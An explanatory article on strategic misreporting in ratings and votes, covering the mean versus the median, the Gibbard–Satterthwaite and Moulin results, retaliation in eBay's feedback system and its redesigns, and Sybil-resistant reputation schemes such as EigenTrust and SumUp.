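# Strategic misreporting in ratings, reviews and feedback systems

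## What a rating system adds up, and what counts as misreporting

A rating system combines many people's judgements into one result that other people use, such as the star average beside a seller's name, a song's place in a chart, the order of posts in a feed, or the score used to train a chatbot. Raters often have a stake in that result, or in how somebody will react to their rating, so they may submit something other than what they think. Economists and computer scientists call this strategic misreporting. They study it partly through social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision, and partly through data from online platforms.

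A person's view is what they think of a seller or a song. Their report is what they submit: a star rating, a like, a vote or a choice between two answers. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines all the reports into one result, such as a mean, a median or a ranking. The formula uses only reports, so an average of 4.6 stars describes what raters submitted. Whether it also describes what they think depends on why each of them gave the rating they did.

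Misreporting means submitting a report that differs from one's own view because of the consequences one expects. Slips and careless clicks do not count, and the word carries no blame. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a textbook chapter on the theory, uses "manipulation" in the same neutral way. Some cases look quite innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* mentions supporters of Ralph Nader, a third-party candidate in the 2000 US presidential election, who voted for Al Gore to stop George W. Bush. They preferred Gore to Bush, but Gore was not their first choice.

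Misreporting is harder to identify in star ratings because nobody has fixed what a star means. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), a study of an online labour market, assumes that raters feel worse the more dishonest they think they are being. Where five stars has come to mean "average", a person who gives five stars to a mediocre job arguably does not feel dishonest. By the definition above, that person is not misreporting, but the resulting average will mislead any newcomer who reads five stars as praise.

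### One rater among ten

Suppose nine customers have rated a café 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The ratings sum to 27, so the mean is 3.0. A tenth customer thinks the café deserves a 4 and wants the displayed mean to be as close to 4 as possible. If she honestly reports 4, the mean becomes 3.1. If she reports 5, it becomes 3.2. She would have to report 13 to bring the mean to 4, so her best option is 5, the top of the scale. In general, a person who thinks the mean is too low does best by reporting the maximum, and a person who thinks it is too high does best by reporting the minimum. The exception is someone whose honest rating is so close to the mean that a smaller exaggeration is enough.

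*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example of downward misreporting on a scale from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks a chatbot's response deserves a 3, and two others give it a 6. If all three report honestly, the mean is 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead, the mean drops to 4, which is closer to her honest rating of 3.

She gains nothing by reporting 0 instead of 3 if the system uses the median, which is the middle report when all of them are sorted, because the median is 6 either way. The café's ten reports have two middle ones, the fifth and the sixth, and both are 3 whether the tenth customer reports 4 or 5.

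The textbook median leaves a little room for misreporting when the number of ratings is even, because it averages the two middle ones. Suppose the café's first nine ratings were instead four 1s, a 3 and four 5s, which also average 3.0. If the tenth customer reports 4, the middle two ratings are 3 and 4, and the median is 3.5. If she reports 5, they are 3 and 5, and the median is the 4 she wanted. Always taking the lower of the two middle ratings, or always the higher, removes the problem.

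### Why most rules reward misreporting and the median need not

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting. Few rules are, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem explains why. Gibbard confirmed a standing conjecture by proving it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite published his own version in 1975. The theorem covers any rule that always picks exactly one winner without using chance, accepts every possible ranking of the options, leaves at least three options able to win, and does not let one person alone decide the outcome. Under any such rule, there is at least one situation in which some voter can get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

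The theorem's conditions matter because some voting rules that fall outside them give voters no reason to lie. Majority voting between two options is one, since a vote against one's favourite can only hurt it. A dictatorship is another, since the dictator has no need to lie and nobody else's ballot counts. The theorem also has to exclude chance, because voters have no reason to lie when one ballot is drawn at random and followed.

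In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fifteen people rank four options under the Borda count, which here gives 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a last. Six of them rank x first, then z, w and y. Eight rank z first, then x, y and w. The remaining voter's true order is y, x, z, w. If everyone is honest, z beats x by 52 points to 51. If the remaining voter instead submits x, y, w, z, then x beats z by 52 to 51, which is the result he prefers. The Borda count is also used outside elections. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that the standard ways of training AI models on human comparisons, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), implicitly contain one.

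Replacing rankings with stars does not by itself remove the incentive to misreport, because Gibbard's result follows from a more general theorem about any procedure that turns people's choices into an outcome, whatever form the ballots take. It does help if people's preferences are limited to single-peaked ones. Preferences are single-peaked when the possible results lie along a line, each person has one favourite point on it, and each likes a result less the further it is from that point in either direction. Tax rates are the usual example. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) says it would be "surprising" if a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% had 70% as a second choice and 40% as a third.

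Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that the theorem does not apply to the median under this restriction. Suppose there is an odd number of raters, the median is 3 and a rater's favourite result is 4. Her honest report is already above the median, so raising it to 5 changes nothing. Lowering it below 3 either changes nothing or lowers the median, moving it further from 4. A rater whose favourite result is 3 already has what she wants. No rater therefore has a reason to lie, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* adds that the same is true of groups of raters who plan their reports together.

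Moulin also described every other rule that is strategyproof on such preferences, treats raters alike, and never picks a result when all of them would prefer another. Each rule takes the median of the n real reports and n − 1 fixed reports, called phantom voters, that the designer chooses in advance. Ten real raters and nine phantoms make nineteen reports, so there is always a single middle report, which avoids the café's problem with pairs. If the designer spreads the phantoms evenly along the scale, the rule approximates the average of people's favourite points and stays strategyproof.

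Whether a median discourages misreporting depends on what the rater wants. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* includes the condition that the rater's only goal is to bring the median closer to her own true rating. A seller's cousin has a different goal. Suppose four strangers have given the seller 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the cousin thinks the service merits a 2 but wants the score to be as high as possible. An honest 2 gives a median of 3, while a false 5 gives a median of 4. The mean would have moved less, from 3.2 to 3.8. Moulin's theorem still holds, in a sense, because the cousin has truthfully reported the result he wants, but his rating doesn't tell shoppers what he thought of the service.

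The median also loses information. Once more than half of a product's ratings are fives, its median is 5, so a product with 51% fives looks the same as one with 99%. This matters most where high ratings are common. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) cites earlier findings that Amazon's ratings have their largest peak at five stars and a small one at one star, and that average ratings on the freelancing platform oDesk rose by a full star in seven years. In *Aggregating Reputation Feedback*, Garcin, Faltings and Jurca (2009) applied several kinds of average to data from a review site and got very different rankings. The median and the mode (the most common rating) were less affected by outliers and biased reviews than the mean.

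Voters with an incentive to misreport may still not do so, because they need to know roughly what the others will do and work out the best response, and people often manage neither. In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2008) found surprisingly little manipulation in laboratory elections under the Borda count, even among participants who knew they had better information than others about the group's preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when participants could also see the others' actual votes.

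Puppe and Rollmann (2021) compared the two formulas directly in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*. Groups of five divided a fixed budget among three projects, using either the mean of their proposals or a median rescaled to fit the budget. Under the mean, participants submitted extreme proposals when the best strategy was easy to spot. Under the median, more of them voted truthfully, though fewer than theory would suggest, because many whose proposals could not change the outcome misreported without harming themselves. The rescaling makes some manipulation possible again, but the opportunities are hard to find, and no participant exploited them. The theory therefore seems to predict behaviour best when the profitable lie is obvious, as it is for a rater who gives a five because the average is too low.

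### One rater, or a hundred, among ten thousand

The café had ten raters, but popular products and songs have thousands, so each new rating counts for very little. If n people have already rated, a new rating moves the mean by its distance from that mean divided by n + 1. With 10,000 raters, one person's extra star raises the mean by 0.0001. *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization* (2008) contrasts this with a political election, since nobody wins or loses and each contributor only shifts an average, by less as the pool grows. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) quotes Condorcet making the general point in 1785 that where there are a great many voters, "each voter's influence is very small".

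Azevedo and Budish (2011) propose a standard in *Strategyproofness in the Large as a Desideratum for Market Design* that separates manipulations that stay profitable as a market grows from those whose profit vanishes. They argue that designers should worry mainly about the first kind. Exaggerating a rating is the second kind when the system takes the mean. The tenth customer in the café gained a tenth of a star by exaggerating, but she would gain only a ten-thousandth in a crowd of 10,000.

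An effect this small will make her stop only if exaggerating has some drawback for her. Pressing 5 takes no more effort than pressing 4, but even slight unease about a false report should outweigh 0.0001 of a star. If five stars no longer feels false to her, she has no reason to stop.

*How opinions are received by online communities* (2009) reports that Amazon then rounded its displayed averages to the nearest half-star, so a tiny shift near a threshold could change the displayed average by half a star. If the average is equally likely to lie anywhere between two thresholds, an extra star from one rater among 10,000 changes the displayed average about once in 5,000 tries, and the expected gain is still 0.0001 stars.

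If 100 of the 10,000 raters agree to add two stars each to their ratings of a song, they add 200 stars to its total and raise its mean by 0.02. That is enough to move a song with a mean of 4.31 above one with a mean of 4.32.

In an election, a coalition begins to have power when its size is roughly the square root of the number of voters, or about 100 people out of 10,000. Earlier theorists had shown that a coalition much smaller than this almost never changes the winner, while a much larger one can almost always elect whomever it likes. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) proved in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* that between those extremes, the coalition's chances rise smoothly with its size. Their proof assumes that people vote independently and that every candidate has a real chance of winning.

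Similar arithmetic applies to star averages. If individual ratings scatter by about one star, chance alone shifts an average of 10,000 of them by about 0.01. Two equally good songs will therefore often differ by 0.01 or 0.02 stars, a gap the bloc could close. But to close a half-star gap, 2,500 people would each have to raise their rating by two stars.

### Four sources of distortion

Steering the result, by exaggerating or by backing a cousin, is only one way in which a score comes apart from what people think.

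Self-selection can make a score misleading even when every report is sincere, because the people who report are not typical of those who could have. Jurca, Garcin and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting incentives and biases in online review forums*, found that users were more motivated to leave feedback when they saw more risk in a transaction, and that a rating partly reflects the gap between the quality a user met and the quality that earlier reviews had led them to expect. *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization* observed that Amazon ratings strayed further from the average as reviews accumulated. It suggested that this happens because writing a review takes effort, and only someone far from the consensus can move the average enough to make it worthwhile. If that is right, having little influence on the score discourages honest people with moderate views from reviewing,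 as well as people who would lie. A strategyproof formula such as the median doesn't correct this, because it still summarizes only the views of those who reported.

Someone with duplicate accounts can also shift a rating without misstating an opinion. The café's first nine ratings have a median of 3. If the tenth customer opens four accounts and honestly reports 4 from each, the median becomes 4. A rating system is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts, and the median does not meet this condition. The extra accounts are called Sybil accounts, and one person with 100 of them has the same power as the bloc.

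The last source of misreporting is the rater's concern about what the rated party will do or suffer. A buyer on eBay's early two-way feedback forum might praise a bad seller for fear of a bad rating in return. A passenger might give a careless driver five stars because the driver was friendly and needs the work. Neither is trying to move an average. The benefit of steering an average is roughly a constant divided by the number of raters, so it approaches zero as more people rate. But the benefit of escaping retaliation or an awkward moment depends on the rater's own report, and is as large when 10,000 others have rated the same seller as when nobody has.

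The passenger has less reason to be kind when the driver already has many ratings. If the driver has 500, a 1 in place of a 5 lowers the average by less than 0.01, so the harm may be slight. But the passenger may not do that calculation, and the driver may see the individual rating.

Courtesy and fear both push ratings up, so the misreports they cause don't cancel out as ratings accumulate, the way independent errors in both directions do. If half of all raters add one star out of politeness, the mean is half a star too high whether there are ten raters or ten million. If most raters do it, the median usually rises too. Raters have less to fear when the rated party can't tell who gave which rating, or can't respond to it.

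## eBay's two-way feedback and fear of retaliation, 1996–2008

For eleven years, sellers on the auction site eBay could see who had given them each rating and rate that person in return. The company opened its feedback forum in February 1996, and at first any member could rate any other for any reason. From February 2000, only the buyer and the seller in a sale could rate each other. Each could leave a positive, neutral or negative rating with a short comment. eBay showed a score beside every member's name, equal to the number of people who had rated them positively minus the number who had rated them negatively.

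Buyers had more to complain about than sellers, because they paid first and then waited for goods that might arrive late, broken or not at all. But a seller's negative feedback could also hurt a buyer's own sales, because eBay kept a single score for each member's buying and selling. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) found in *Engineering Trust* that about 65% of traders had both bought and sold.

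Ratings appeared on the site immediately, so whoever rated second knew what the other had written. A seller could wait for the buyer's rating and punish a complaint with a negative one, even if the buyer had paid the same day. In the 1999 sales studied in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002), the median buyer had a score of 8 and the median seller 33. If neither had any earlier complaints, an exchange of negatives would leave the buyer with 8 positive ratings out of 9 and the seller with 33 out of 34.

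Sellers knew that buyers' fear of retaliation was useful to them. *eBay Hacks*, a handbook published by O'Reilly, advised readers that "often the fear of retaliation can work to your advantage". It also defended the threat, arguing that people who faced no consequences would leave negative feedback far too freely.

Sellers could retaliate even if a buyer waited until the feedback period was almost over, though some buyers thought otherwise. eBay promised members 90 days to leave feedback, and one forum user advised others to post a negative rating in the last few hours so that the seller would have no time to reply. A company called Auctionhawk sold this as a service. But Klein, Lambertz and colleagues (2009) worked through the site's rules in *The actual structure of eBay's feedback mechanism* and found that a first rating gave the other party at least another 90 days to respond. Buyers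 seem to have tried waiting anyway. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) note in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* that negative ratings became much more likely towards the end of the period.

From 2004 sellers had a further reason to retaliate, because eBay began to let a buyer and a seller withdraw their ratings of each other if both agreed. A buyer who had left a deserved negative rating gained nothing by withdrawing it unless the seller had given her one too. She could then clear her own record only by agreeing to withdraw the rating she had given him. Klein and colleagues (2009) point out that a seller might therefore retaliate against a buyer he had no complaint about, to have something to trade. If she accepted, later buyers saw neither negative rating.

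### Ratings that matched too well

Resnick and Zeckhauser studied 36,233 sales of items listed on one day in February 1999. Buyers rated the seller in 52% of these sales, and 99.1% of their ratings were positive. Sellers rated the buyer in 61%, and 98.1% of theirs were positive. When both left a rating, the seller's was nearly always positive if the buyer's was, but only 39% of the time if the buyer's was neutral or negative.

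Resnick and Zeckhauser acknowledged that agreement between the two ratings does not prove retaliation, because a parcel lost in the post can leave both people angry. The order of the ratings gives stronger evidence. Bolton and colleagues measured how closely the two ratings matched in some 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007, using a correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. Some of that gap could be innocent, since a seller who rates as soon as the money arrives can't yet know that the buyer will dislike the goods.

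The speed of the replies is harder to explain without retaliation. Sellers who answered a negative rating with a negative took a median of about 18 hours, compared with three days for sellers who gave a negative to a buyer who had praised them. Where both ratings were bad, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases, compared with a little over 70% where both were good.

Much of the reciprocity was friendly. Sellers rated buyers 87% of the time if the buyer had already rated them and 51% of the time if the buyer had not, and many wrote to buyers promising praise in return for praise. Jian, MacKie-Mason and Resnick (2010) estimated in *I Scratched Yours* that traders give feedback only after receiving it 20–23% of the time. This reciprocity helped get successful sales onto the record.

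Sellers may also have reduced complaints by praising buyers first. In the 1999 data, satisfied sellers who rated first received a neutral or negative rating in 0.07% of sales, compared with 0.81% for those who waited or never rated. But sellers who answer messages promptly may both praise buyers sooner and have happier customers, which could also explain the difference.

### Counting the complaints that nobody made

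A buyer who feared retaliation could leave no rating instead of a false one. This wasn't misreporting, but it still kept her complaint out of the seller's score.

*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) tries to estimate how many complaints were missing from eBay's feedback record. Its data cover 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002 and show who left feedback on each sale and in what order. The method relies on each sale having two witnesses, the buyer and the seller. Sellers left no feedback in 16% of the sales that buyers rated positively, but in 44% of those that buyers rated neutral or negative.

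The share of sales that neither side rated supports the same conclusion. Buyers left no feedback in 32% of sales and sellers left none in 23%. If these decisions were independent, neither side would have left feedback in about 7% of sales. The actual figure was 12%, and shared bad experiences would explain the excess.

Dellarocas and Wood turned this reasoning into equations. They assumed that each trader has a good, mediocre or bad experience, and then either reports it truthfully or says nothing. Each trader can leave one of three ratings or stay silent, so a transaction has 16 possible feedback patterns, and the frequency of each can be measured from the data. These 16 frequencies are enough to estimate the model's 15 unknowns, which are how often each of the nine combinations of experiences occurs and how likely a buyer or a seller is to report each kind of experience.

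A fuller version also used the timing of the ratings and allowed one person's rating to affect what the other did next. It estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied, and that 85.7% of sellers were satisfied. If the seller had not yet rated, 68% of satisfied buyers would leave a rating, compared with fewer than 3% of mildly dissatisfied buyers and about 79% of very dissatisfied ones, though the 79% figure has a wide margin of error.

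Praise from the seller made mildly dissatisfied buyers even less likely to say so, which fits the 1999 pattern, but it made very dissatisfied buyers more likely to complain. Dellarocas and Wood suggest that the very dissatisfied buyers felt safe from retaliation because the seller could rate them only once and had already done so.

The 20.4% estimate is less precise than its decimal place implies. It represents some 10,000 buyers, of whom only 163 left a neutral rating, so the model infers nearly all of them from silence. If buyers and sellers usually don't leave feedback on a two-dollar coin, for example, the model may count their silence as disappointment, which would inflate the estimate. The assumption that posted feedback is honest lowers it, because a frightened buyer who left false praise counts as satisfied. It seems safer to conclude that unspoken complaints greatly outnumbered posted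 ones than to rely on any exact figure.

### Escrow or a private rating

A site can stop a seller from retaliating against a buyer's complaint by hiding it until the seller has rated the buyer. Malaga (2013) proposed this in *The Retaliatory Feedback Problem*, calling it feedback escrow. Bolton and colleagues considered a version in which the site holds each rating until both parties have submitted one or the deadline has passed. Airbnb later adopted a similar system.

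Some marketplaces already used blind ratings. RentACoder, where programmers bid for jobs, adopted them in May 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. But the average rating did not change significantly, so clients did not become noticeably harsher once they were safe from retaliation. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, which kept ratings hidden for 21 days, 19% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on eBay's American site. Differences in postal service or rating habits might explain much of that gap.

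Escrow may reduce the number of ratings, because traders can no longer encourage the other side to rate them by rating first. It also lets a seller who expects a bad rating delay its publication by not rating the buyer before the deadline. Klein and colleagues (2009) warned that if eBay combined escrow with mutual withdrawal, every trader would do well to submit a negative rating and negotiate its withdrawal once the ratings were published.

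The alternative design left the public ratings unchanged and gave buyers an extra rating that sellers could neither trace nor answer. Bolton and colleagues, who were advising eBay, compared the two designs with the existing rules in a Cologne laboratory in April 2007. Their 192 participants traded for 60 rounds. In each round, a seller offered a good to three buyers, whose private values for it lay between 100 and 300 units. The highest bidder won and paid roughly the second-highest bid. The seller then chose what quality to deliver, from 0% to 100%, with full quality costing the seller 100 units.

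If a buyer who valued the good at 200 won it for 150 and the seller delivered full quality, each gained 50. If the seller delivered nothing, he gained 150 and the buyer lost 150. Afterwards, each could rate the other for a fee of one unit. The software collected the payment, so buyers could not cheat and sellers had no honest grounds for rating them negatively. Participants took turns as buyer and seller, so a bad score received as a buyer would hurt them when they sold.

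| | eBay's existing rules | Blind ratings | Existing rules plus a private rating by the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' public ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Increase in gains from trade | – | 16% (not significant) | 27% |

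Buyers praised perfect goods and condemned worthless ones under all three systems, but they judged goods of between 40% and 99% quality more severely under both new designs. Sellers delivered goods of clearly higher quality with the private rating, by about 20 percentage points. Quality rose by about half as much with blind ratings, which could have been due to chance. The experiment had only eight independent groups of traders for each system, so it could detect only large effects. It also gave sellers no way to delay a bad rating under the blind system, so its results, if anything, overstate how well that system would work.

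### The same buyer, in public and in private

eBay chose the private rating. It tried the new system in several countries from March 2007 and introduced it worldwide in May. Alongside the old public rating, a buyer could now award one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping time and shipping charges. The seller saw only averages, and only after at least ten buyers had rated him.

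Buyers could now rate the same sale twice, once where the seller could see their rating and once where he couldn't. Bolton and colleagues compared the two ratings and found that about 15% of buyers whose private ratings averaged one star had left a positive public rating, as had 30% of those whose private ratings averaged two stars.

Buyers who hid their dissatisfaction almost always avoided retaliation. When a buyer privately gave one star but praised the seller publicly, the seller gave her a negative rating 0.4% of the time, compared with 47% when she also complained publicly.

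Field data rarely give more direct evidence of misreporting than this. Some of these buyers may have been polite rather than afraid, and a few may have misread the scale. Such cases were also rare. Private averages of one or two stars made up slightly less than 2% of the total, so false praise of this kind affected at most about 0.6% of the sales that buyers rated both ways. If Dellarocas and Wood are even roughly right, buyers who were unhappy with a sale were far more likely to say nothing than to lie.

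The private ratings were also lenient. In the first four months, sellers with only positive public ratings averaged 4.84 stars for the accuracy of their descriptions, according to the 2009 paper by Klein and colleagues. Sellers with 95% or fewer positive ratings, a very poor record by eBay's standards, still averaged 4.47.

### Sellers lose the negative rating

In January 2008 eBay announced that from May sellers could leave buyers only a positive rating or none. The company said that buyers were "more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback", and that sellers now retaliated eight times as often as buyers did, a sharp rise over a few years. Published data are consistent with a rise, as far as they can be compared. In 1999 sellers answered 19% of neutral and negative ratings with a negative, compared with 47% for one-star buyers in 2007.

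Klein, Lambertz and Stahl studied whether sellers behaved better once buyers could complain safely. They could not tell from public ratings, because the new rule also changed what buyers were willing to say in them. The private stars were a better measure, since sellers had never been able to retaliate against those. The study followed about 15,000 members until July 2009. These members had been selling in five categories, from laptops to model trains.

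After the change, the average private rating rose from 4.71 to 4.76 stars. Because sellers' averages were tightly packed, that was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers with below-median ratings improved by 0.09 stars and the rest by 0.03. Bad sellers did not leave any faster than before. About 1% of sellers dropped out each month, and the change had no measurable effect on that rate. Klein and colleagues conclude that careless sellers found it easier to improve than to leave. In 470 negative comments from before the change, the most common complaint was poor communication, at 43%, which is easy to fix, but 38% concerned goods that had never arrived.

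The study compares the same sellers before and after May 2008, so anything else that changed for all of them that spring could be part of the effect. Buyers could leave private stars only together with a public rating, so those too afraid to rate publicly had left neither. If the new rule brought these buyers back, their stars should have lowered the average, a likely bias against the study's finding.

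The change that brought this improvement also meant that sellers could no longer warn one another about buyers who didn't pay, or respond with a rating of their own when a buyer threatened a bad one to get a refund. Bolton and colleagues had heard only anecdotal reports of such blackmail from eBay traders under the old rules. eBay later took further steps against buyers' abuse of feedback, and it abolished mutual withdrawal to stop people from bargaining over ratings.

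Scores stayed bunched at the top. In June 2009, a year after the change, at least three quarters of the members in the study who had received public ratings in the previous twelve months had a 100% positive record. Better service may explain part of this, but Resnick and Zeckhauser had suggested a reason unrelated to fear in 2002. They thought eBay's members had adopted a norm of courtesy, under which people praised a trading partner or said nothing. The private star ratings were bunched as well, with half of all sellers between 4.73 and 4.88. A seller with 4.5 stars was among the lowest-rated 5%.

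## Fake accounts and the first methods for limiting them, 2000–2011

From 2000, only the two parties to an eBay sale could rate each other, so a fake rating required at least a fake sale. Most sites that collect votes ask only for an account, and one person can open many. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) mentions an online poll on the best computer science school in which students ran scripts that voted repeatedly for their own school. It also mentions companies that used votes from large numbers of fake accounts to push clients' videos to the top of YouTube.

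The use of many fake identities by one person is called a Sybil attack, a name that comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper discusses peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers store files for one another without a central server. A user might keep copies of a backup on five strangers' machines so that no single stranger can destroy it, but the extra copies give no protection if one person controls all five machines. Douceur argued that without a trusted authority to verify identities, a computer has no practical way to tell whether five identities belong to five people or to one.

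### One computer posing as many

His model favors the defenders by assuming that every message reaches everybody and that nobody can jam the network or break the encryption. But a computer still has no information about a stranger except the messages it receives. It can confirm that two accounts belong to different parties only by giving them a task too big for one party, such as solving two hard puzzles within a short time or storing two large blocks of random data.

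The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to pass, so an attacker with 50 times that machine's computing power can pass as 50 machines. The tests must also take place simultaneously. Otherwise the attacker can pass any number of them one after another, using a new name each time.

Members could instead vouch for newcomers, but this fails in a similar way. If three members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to admit any number of others. If members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine can approach them in separate groups under different names. When five members must vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can divide 1,000 honest members into groups of five and obtain 200 identities.

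Douceur concluded that to prevent fake identities, a network without a central authority would need members with nearly equal resources, simultaneous checks across the whole system, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers. He thought these conditions unrealistic in any large system. Shops and review sites have a central operator, so his argument doesn't rule out identifying their users. But an operator that asks only for an email address gives up most of that advantage.

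Checking identities properly is expensive and reduces users' privacy, drawbacks that later proof-of-personhood schemes try to lessen. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it covered either recommended certified identities or described the problem without solving it. The alternative to checking identities is to let fake accounts in and limit what they can do.

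### Trust that spreads along links

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a way for members of a file-sharing network to pool their experience of one another. Each member counts its good downloads from every other member, subtracts the bad ones, and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides each result by the sum of all its results, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Without that step, attackers could award each other unlimited trust.

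Each member then asks the members it trusts whom they trust, and weights each answer by its trust in the member who gave it. If i's trust in j is c<sub>ij</sub>, then i's second-hand trust in k is the sum of c<sub>ij</sub>c<sub>jk</sub> over every j. Repeating this with friends of friends eventually gives every member the same set of scores. Google's PageRank uses a similar method to score web pages by the links between them.

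Attackers who trusted only each other would keep any trust that reached them. Kamvar and colleagues therefore choose a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers, and return a fixed share of all trust to them at every step. Each step replaces the scores t with (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap, where C is the table of trust values, p divides trust among the pre-trusted members, and a is the share returned to them.

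This weakens the ring but doesn't remove its advantage. Suppose a is 0.1 and honest members pass a small amount of trust, f, to a fake account at each step. If the account passes its trust on to honest members, it holds 0.9f. If it circulates the trust around a ring of fakes, the ring's total T satisfies T = 0.9(T + f), so T is 9f, ten times as much. In general, the ring multiplies the fakes' trust by 1/a, and Tran and colleagues criticise EigenTrust for this amplification.

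EigenTrust still did well in simulations. When 40% of members were malicious and working together, about 87% of downloads were bad without it and about 10% with it. Honest members' mistakes accounted for much of that 10%. Attackers did better when they divided the work. Some shared good files to earn trust and passed that trust to partners who shared only bad files. For 500 good uploads, they caused about 5,000 bad downloads, twice as many as attackers who each mixed good files with bad.

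EigenTrust's allowance for newcomers is more vulnerable to fake accounts. The system directs 10% of downloads to members with no trust, who could otherwise never earn any. An attacker can dominate that group with thousands of new accounts, using each one once and then discarding it, which leaves honest newcomers almost no chance of being selected. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed requiring some effort to create each account, such as reading distorted text from an image.

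*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved a more general limit. A reputation formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and gives no account special treatment. No useful symmetric formula can be Sybil-proof, because an attacker can build a copy of the entire network out of fake accounts. The fake counterpart of the most respected member then has the same pattern of links as the original, so a symmetric formula must give both the same score.

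A formula can avoid this result by measuring trust from a particular starting point. One such formula gives every link a capacity and scores a person by the maximum trust that can flow to them from the member who is asking, so different members may see different scores for the same person. Trust can reach an attacker's fake accounts only through his existing links to honest people, so creating more accounts cannot increase the flow to him. EigenTrust also has a starting point, its pre-trusted members, but the ring's tenfold gain shows that having one is not enough.

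### SumUp: about one bogus vote per link

Protecting reputations is not enough to protect a vote. Tran and colleagues point out that an attacker's fake accounts may have almost as good a reputation as he does, and each of them can vote. Their system, SumUp, limits the number of votes that can pass through a link.

SumUp sends tickets outward through the network from a trusted account called the collector. Each member who receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among links leading further out. Each of the collector's own links can carry as many votes as it received tickets. Every other link can carry one more vote than the number of tickets it received, so links too far out to receive any can still carry one vote each.

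Suppose a collector gives three tickets to each of two friends, Ana and Ben. Ana keeps one and passes one each to Carl and Dina. Ben keeps one and passes one each to Ed and Fay. An attacker has persuaded Fay to befriend him and has connected 1,000 fake accounts to his own. Fay has no tickets left to pass on, so her link to him can carry only one vote. If Ana, Ben, Carl, Dina and Ed vote against an article and the fakes all vote for it, a simple count gives 1,000 to 5 in favour, while SumUp counts one vote for and five against.

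The attacker could get more votes counted if he were closer to the collector. In Fay's place, he would have a link that can carry two votes. In Ben's place, the link could carry three, which is half of all the votes SumUp could count.

Too few tickets would exclude honest votes, while too many would let more votes through the links near the attacker. SumUp starts with 100 tickets and doubles the number whenever the votes it collects exceed half the number of tickets. Tran and colleagues proved that if attackers' links are few and randomly placed in a well-connected network, each of those links will let through about one bogus vote on average.

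SumUp was tested on the networks of YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial network, with 100 links added from honest users to attackers. It let through about one bogus vote for each of these links and counted over 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted. An earlier method, SybilLimit, let through about 30 per link on the YouTube network. SybilLimit fixes a list of acceptable accounts in advance, whereas SumUp adjusts to the number of people voting on each item.

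The result was much worse when one of the collector's four links led to an attacker. With 400 honest voters, the attacker got 800 bogus votes counted. SumUp can recover if the collector marks votes as malicious, because it then penalises every link on the path to the voter who cast them. One round of penalties cut the 800 bogus votes to 97. But the collector needs an objective reason to penalise a vote, such as praise for a file that turns out to be corrupt, rather than praise for a song the collector dislikes.

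Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on votes from Digg, a site where users voted news articles onto a front page with several million views a day. They used Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector. SumUp rejected more than half of the early votes on about 800 of the 137,480 articles that had reached the front page. In a random sample of 30 of these, half showed signs of manipulation. The most common sign was a large share of voters who had registered on the day the article was submitted, though a writer's friends might also register that day to vote. Five articles showed stronger evidence of manipulation: about 30 accounts with similar names, all created that day, were linked to a single voter.

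Most of the rejected votes on suspicious articles came from accounts outside the main connected network. SumUp also can't count votes from honest newcomers who have no links. About 12% of all votes on Digg came from outside that network, so using SumUp there would have discarded some genuine users' votes along with the fake ones.

### What a link to an honest person costs

SumUp's protection depends entirely on links to honest people being hard to get. Its designers assumed that links reflect offline relationships and require both people's consent. But many social network users accept requests from strangers. If one stranger in ten accepts, a script that sends 10,000 requests will gain 1,000 links, and potentially 1,000 votes.

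Fake accounts on the Chinese network Renren show that attackers do seek links to honest users. More than 70% of the fakes identified had no links to other fakes. This undermines methods that look for a tight cluster of fakes with few links to everyone else. SumUp doesn't need the fakes to form a cluster, but each new link to an honest user gives the attacker roughly one more vote.

The cap also limits the number of bogus votes rather than their share of the total. A hundred bogus votes would hardly affect an item with 10,000 honest votes, but the median article on Digg received two votes.

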